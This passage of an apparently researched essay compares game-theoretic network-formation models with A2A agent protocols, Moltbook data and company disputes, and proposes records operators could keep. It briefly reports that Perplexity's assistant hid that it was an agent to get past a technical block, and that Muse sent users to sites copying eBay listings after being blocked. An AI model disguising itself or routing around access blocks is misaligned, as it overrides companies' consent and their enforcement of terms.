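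A refusal can also be part of a negotiation. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon's chief executive told investors in October 2025 that the company was "having conversations" with possible agent partners. Amazon might therefore accept outside agents on the right terms.

### How the models' assumptions compare

Alaa and colleagues assume that one agent can form a link alone and bears its whole cost. Under A2A, one agent starts the exchange, but the other agent's operator pays for the computing that produces the answer unless it charges a fee. That operator can also require authentication and refuse requests. Models in which both sides must consent and each bears some cost therefore fit A2A better.

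An agent that hides what it is can sometimes get past a technical block and form a link without the company's consent, as Perplexity's assistant did. Whether a link needs consent in practice therefore depends on how well the company can detect agents and enforce its terms of service.

The two sides also benefit unequally, whereas in the model each gets everything the other knows. *A2ABreak* (2026) explains that A2A agents work together without revealing their memory or reasoning. The agent that asks gets an answer, while the one that replies may learn little beyond the question. This is closer to the one-way links in some of the experiments with people.

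A2A agents can pass on results they received from other agents, but they don't do so automatically. Each additional agent that relays a result adds delay and usually more processing by a language model.

Content can also change as it spreads. Li measured how quickly features of an original Moltbook post faded in the replies beneath it. In threads that autonomous agents started, the features halved within 0.72 steps, so about 38% would remain after one step. In threads that people started, they halved within 0.58 steps, which would leave about 30%. If information faded as quickly, the δ of the connections model would be between 0.3 and 0.4, compared with 0.8 in the earlier example. However, agents that try to pass on facts would probably preserve more, because replies are not attempts to relay a message faithfully.

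Relay can also give an agent access to a company's information after the company has blocked it. When eBay blocked Muse, the assistant sometimes sent users to other sites that copied eBay's listings.

In the model, agents know how much everyone's information overlaps. In A2A, an Agent Card lists an agent's skills but not the information it holds, and the protocol has no way to check that the card's claims are true. An optional digital signature can show who published the card, but not whether the agent has the skills listed.

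The lender's agent could therefore learn that the insurer's agent answers questions about houses, but not that the two agents have many of the same sale prices. It could estimate the overlap by asking a few test questions, which would be cheap if the insurer charged little per request.

The models have a fixed set of agents, but on Moltbook only about 12% of registered agents posted or commented during the period that *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* covers. Li found that 75.4% of the agents first classified as autonomous later disappeared. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand after the shutdown, so normal turnover may be lower.

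Turnover among agents makes it riskier to pay upfront for a link and gives a group less time to reach an equilibrium. Turnover matters less when agents pay per request, as they can under A2A, because they lose little when a partner disappears.

### Why outsiders cannot calculate the price of anarchy

Moltbook has plenty of public data, but its agents have no defined payoffs. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that agents receive no reward for taking part. Votes are a poor substitute for payoffs because 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. The data on links is also incomplete, since Holtz could see each agent's follower count but not the full network of who followed whom.

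An outsider can see A2A agents' public cards but not the requests that agents send, the fees they pay or the value of the answers. A missing link between two agents may mean that the provider refused it, that the client thought it too expensive, or that neither knew about the other.

Operators could answer some of these questions by keeping records of:

- every request, including those that a provider refused and the reason;
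- the fees, tokens and time that each side spent;
- which agents have the same owner;
- what each agent knew before the exchange;
- how well each agent did its task afterwards.

Operators could also estimate what each link was worth by switching off a small, random share of links and measuring how much worse the agents did. They would have to include effects on agents that the link did not connect.

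The best possible network would still be hard to find. Ten agents have 45 possible links, which can form about 35 trillion different networks. But operators could calculate an upper limit on the loss without testing them all. They could give a copy of each agent all the group's information and measure how well it did. If extra information never makes an agent worse off, no network could achieve more than the sum of those results. If the group's actual welfare after costs is positive, dividing the sum by that welfare would give an upper limit on how many times better a different network could be.

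Rival companies might be unwilling to pool their information even for a test. A neutral party could run the test, or the companies could use old data that no longer has commercial value.
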